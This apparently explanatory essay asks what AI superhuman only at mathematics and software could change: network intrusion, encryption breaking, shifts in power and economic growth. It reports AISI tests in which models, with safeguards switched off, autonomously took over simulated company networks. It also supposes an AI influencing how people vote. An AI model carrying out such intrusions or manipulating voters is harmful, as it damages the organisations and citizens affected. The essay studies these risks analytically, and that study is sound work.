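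The idea that economics or politics works the same way is speculative. Elections are an unpromising place to look for complicated patterns, because there have been few of them and the conditions change each time, whereas language models learned from an enormous amount of text. Such patterns are easier to find in places like factories, where sensors can record millions of similar events. But people have misjudged the limits of prediction before, as the improvement in hurricane forecasts showed.

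An AI might be able to influence events that it can't predict especially well. For example, it might forecast an election no better than a good analyst but still be able to change how people vote. And where people already predict nearly as well as possible, an AI that matched them could do the same work faster and in many more copies.

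## What could AI that excels only in mathematics and software change in the world?

If AI became far better than people at mathematics and software but stayed about as good at everything else as it was in 2026, it could still matter a great deal. This is because banks, armies and power grids depend on software, and they protect their secrets with encryption that works only as long as certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

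### Breaking into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then spent five months on a much harder network called Zero Energy. It follows many of the practices security experts recommend, and its designers left no deliberate weak point, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

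GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that it finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The test was easier than most real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. The results are good evidence that AI can find its own way through a well-built network, but they don't show that it could get past people watching for it.

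Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI in digital fields such as cybersecurity. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to help attackers more, for reasons Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, which is the kind of feedback AI learns from best. A defender often can't tell whether a change has made a network safer, and a bad change can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so someone has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

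Chismon's argument is strongest for defending live networks. Fixes made to faulty code before anyone attacks it are much easier to check, as Claude's security proofs for open-source libraries show. Linux developers fixed more than a thousand security flaws in its core in a single month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, but a fix protects only the people who install it.

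In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using existing criminal tools to exploit familiar weaknesses. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which posed a risk mainly to organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

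### Weakening encryption

RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers when you know only their product. Cryptographers test its strength with a set of challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit one. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the two primes given in Weis's *RSA-896* (2026).

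These records came from better engineering, not new mathematics. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that AI agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines.

By the standard formula for the best known factoring method, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to break as the 896-bit number, and a 2,048-bit key, the usual size today, takes about 35 billion times as much. Older 1,024-bit keys are therefore within reach of organisations with large numbers of chips, and Google DeepMind's agents have since helped cryptographers find cheaper ways to attack them (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). The larger keys remain safe unless someone finds a much better method.

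AI has also found new mathematics that is relevant to encryption. Governments are replacing RSA because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break it. Two of the main American replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on November 30 Anthropic published a quantum method of attacking some lattice problems, which it had found with unreleased Claude models.

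The method is important because its running time grows slowly as the lattice gets larger. If an attack on a lattice of size $n$ takes $2^n$ steps, doubling $n$ from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the work by a number with 309 digits. The running time of Anthropic's method grows roughly like $n^{\log_2 n}$, so the same doubling multiplies the work by only about two million.

This doesn't endanger current encryption. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found that using the method to break even the weakest version of the new standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical. The standards also gain strength by adding more lattice components of a fixed size, so the slow growth doesn't apply to them directly.

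CIRG expects improvements to the attack, but it doesn't know whether they will ever make it practical to break real systems. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards and designing systems so their owners can quickly switch to another kind of encryption. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for a slower kind of encryption that uses less structured lattices, so superhuman mathematics can help defenders too.

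### Cheap software and new theory

AI that made reliable software cheap would benefit many people. A small charity could have a program written for its own needs, and a government could replace an old tax system whose programmers have retired. Someone would still have to decide what the new system should do in thousands of unusual cases, so the total cost of the project would fall by a smaller percentage than the cost of writing the code.

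Pure mathematics seldom has immediate uses, but a result about computation can quickly lead to others. OpenAI recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. According to CIRG, the refutation has already led to attacks that are slightly faster in theory against some lattices and don't need a quantum computer.

### How could this shift power?

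A state that can read its rival's messages has an advantage even if its own factories and clinics are no better than before. It needs only one working attack, and it gains most by keeping that attack secret. Anthropic shared its lattice results with outside cryptographers and the US government on November 16 and published them two weeks later, but the owner of a practical attack might use it secretly for years.

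Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack that state first. Within a country, someone with secret access to the best systems could use them against its institutions.

Who gains also depends on whether the feedback loops extend beyond software. Forethought expects a software-only explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also required better chip technology, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If it required more factories and robots, China and the Gulf states might play a larger role.

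Companies could gain power over each other in the same way. The developer of the best model for finding security flaws can decide which banks and software makers use it first, and the rest are at risk if attackers get a similar model before they do. The developer has this advantage only while it stays ahead. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI could preserve existing checks on power, and that advances which favour defence could even make the world more stable.

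### Why might economic output hardly rise?

An industry can be important to national security and still contribute little to economic growth. Suppose an industry accounts for 5% of the economy, and AI makes it 1,000 times more productive. The effect on total output depends on σ, which here measures how easily the industry's products can replace other things.

If σ is 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, other products can partly give way to the one that has become cheap. Total output is then multiplied by

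$$1000^{0.05} \approx 1.41$$

so the economy produces about 41% more.

If σ is 0, the economy needs every product in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. A thousand times as many wheels would not produce any more cars. But the industry can now make the wheels it used to make with almost none of its workers and equipment, which can move to the other 95% of the economy. Total output is multiplied by

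$$\frac{1}{0.95 + 0.05/1000} \approx 1.053$$

so the economy produces only about 5% more. This is the same formula as Amdahl's law.

The table adds two other values of σ and assumes that workers and equipment can move freely.

| σ | Rise in total output if 5% of the economy becomes 1,000 times more productive | Rise if its productivity becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 11% |
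| 1 | 41% | No limit |
| 2 | About 51-fold | No limit |

The last row would require people to accept software in place of most of their food, housing and medical care. Values below 1 are more plausible for the economy as a whole. Computing has become far cheaper since the 1980s, but information technology still accounts for less than 5% of American output. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown much larger.

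### Weak links

Economists call inputs that hold back everything else "weak links". *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which is named after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Better engines could not have made up for the faulty seal.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than the productivity of people doing comparable tasks. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. But as machines take over more tasks, the remaining human tasks hold back a larger part of the economy.

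According to Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk on this model, GDP would rise by only about 2% if productivity in today's software tasks became infinite, because software is a small part of the economy. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can do enormous calculations almost instantly, but people still have to choose which calculations to do and which hypotheses to test.

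The 2% figure covers only work that is already software. Cheap software could also take over bookkeeping, scheduling and other office work, even if AI itself became no better at anything outside mathematics and code. If it took over another 10% of all work in the economy, the gain from making the work done by software free would rise from about 2% to about 14%, assuming fixed proportions.

Partial automation can have a large effect once it covers enough tasks. If AI did 90% of all work for free and the displaced workers moved to the remaining 10%, output would rise tenfold, even if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. Over ten years, that would be growth of about 26% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the general point that a one-time gain can look like explosive growth if it happens quickly. AI that excels only in mathematics and software would presumably fall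 far short of 90%, so this argument applies mainly to AI whose skills spread to other fields.

According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones expects AI to be transformative eventually but to have only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. In his fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), and thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. The finding by Davidson and his co-authors that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks also suggests faster growth. Both arguments assume that AI will take over far more than mathematics and software.

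Jones points out that weak links can also make the risks of narrow AI larger than its benefits. Suppose an attacker halves the output of an industry that makes up 5% of the economy. If σ is 1, total output falls by about 3%. If the economy needs everything in fixed proportions and nobody can move workers in time, total output falls by half. With fixed proportions, making the same industry 1,000 times better adds only 5%. A payment system is closer to the fixed-proportions case, because most shops can't sell anything without one. Jones gives hacking the financial system as an example of how AI that is superhuman only at software could do great harm.

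### How quickly would people use it?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of invention. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the much slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power.

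Organizations could be slow to adopt new software even if AI makes it cheap. A hospital that receives an excellent new records system still has to move its old records, train its nurses, and decide who is responsible when the system is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, partly because regulators and users have good reason to be cautious.

AI might shorten some of this delay, because connecting a new system to several old ones often takes a lot of programming that AI could do quickly. The hospital could then try three designs instead of one, though AI could not make nurses trust the result.

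Attackers face far fewer delays in adopting AI. They don't have to train a workforce or satisfy a regulator, and they usually lose little when an attack fails. The NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks increase within about three months. Slow adoption could therefore delay the benefits of narrow AI more than the harm.

### From software to the physical world

The best reply to the economists is that better software can improve physical things in at least four ways without AI becoming good at physical work in general.

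| Route | What AI could do | What would slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Find layouts and circuits that do more with each chip | Adapting factories, printing chips and building new plants |
| Robot control | Write and improve the programs that move robots | Building robots, and safety rules for using them near people |
| Simulation | Try thousands of designs before anyone makes one | Measurements that only experiments can supply, and official approval |
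| Directing human labour | Plan routes, shifts and the order of work on a building site | Training, incomplete information, and the speed at which people work |

**Chip design** is the closest of these to what such AI would already do well. Forethought thinks chip technology could improve a millionfold, but only about a hundredfold with the present kind of chip. Existing factories could make some better designs without being refitted, so companies would probably try those first. Even then, producing enough new chips to matter takes many months.

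**Robot control** could eventually have a much larger effect. If robots can build and run the factories that make robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build new ones. This is why Forethought is most confident about acceleration in the chip production loop. But it also expects AI to automate that loop last, because the loop includes many kinds of physical work and robotics has been slow to improve. Better control software also doesn't shorten the time a new factory's concrete takes to set.

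Simulation works best when scientists already know the equations. An aircraft designer can test a wing on a computer because the equations of air flow are well understood. But a drug may bind to the right protein in a simulation and still make patients ill for a reason nobody thought to include. If a medicine takes ten years to develop and two of those years are spent on computer work, perfect software would still leave eight years of development.

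**Directing human labour** needs no new machines. Planning deliveries is largely a mathematical problem, and a better plan can let the same drivers make more deliveries. If drivers spend a quarter of their time on unnecessary detours, a perfect plan would raise their output by a third. Further gains would require faster vans or faster loading. Teaching an untrained worker to repair a boiler would require knowledge of boilers, which AI would not get from mathematics.

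Together, the four routes could transform the physical economy, though probably over years or decades. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which a rapid software explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain, and a slower explosion in chips or production follows. The software explosion would then change AI and computer security long before the slower one changed much in ordinary factories.

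Chan and colleagues add that even AI superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining unusual materials and complying with regulations all take time. These delays can also favour harm over protection. AI might help someone design a virus as quickly as it helps others design a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, transport and administer a vaccine.

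### What could statistics show?

If the weak-links argument is right, then as AI makes it easier for scientists to think of hypotheses, testing them should become the bottleneck, and untested ideas should pile up.

Science could still speed up while the backlog of untested hypotheses grew. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 12 hypotheses a year and test 10. With AI, it thinks of 20 and tests 14. Its backlog now grows by six a year instead of two, even though it tests 40% more hypotheses.

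The backlog also would not show whether the extra hypotheses were any good, since AI might produce many that a scientist would once have quickly dismissed. A better sign of faster science would be a rise in the number of hypotheses that survive testing each year.

Output per hour of work is the most useful measure of AI's effect on the whole economy, because a large effect would soon appear in it. If AI raised output per hour by 10% within a year, for example, the increase would be obvious.

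Small effects are much harder to detect. If unlimited software adds 2% to output over five years, it raises annual growth by only 0.4 percentage points, which normal fluctuations in the statistics could easily hide.

We also can't tell from one year's productivity figure whether AI is failing to spread or organisations are still learning how to use it. Electricity would have looked disappointing in the productivity statistics for decades. We would learn almost nothing about a shift in power from output per hour, because a government that learned to read another's messages would not produce more per hour as a result.

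### Would society have more time?

Chan and colleagues argue that society might have more time to respond if AI is superhuman only in narrow areas. This seems right for dangers that require broad ability, such as AI that could run an army or a government without people. Governments could use the time to find out how the strongest systems behave, and companies could learn to supervise them on work where mistakes are easier to detect.

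The extra time would help much less with dangers that come from the narrow skills themselves. An AI that can't treat patients can still attack a hospital's insecure network. Organisations still have to install fixes, replace old equipment and change their encryption, and budgets and staffing limit how fast they can do much of that work. In AISI's tests, AI systems went from first succeeding against a small, weakly defended network to repeatedly succeeding against a hardened one in about eight months.
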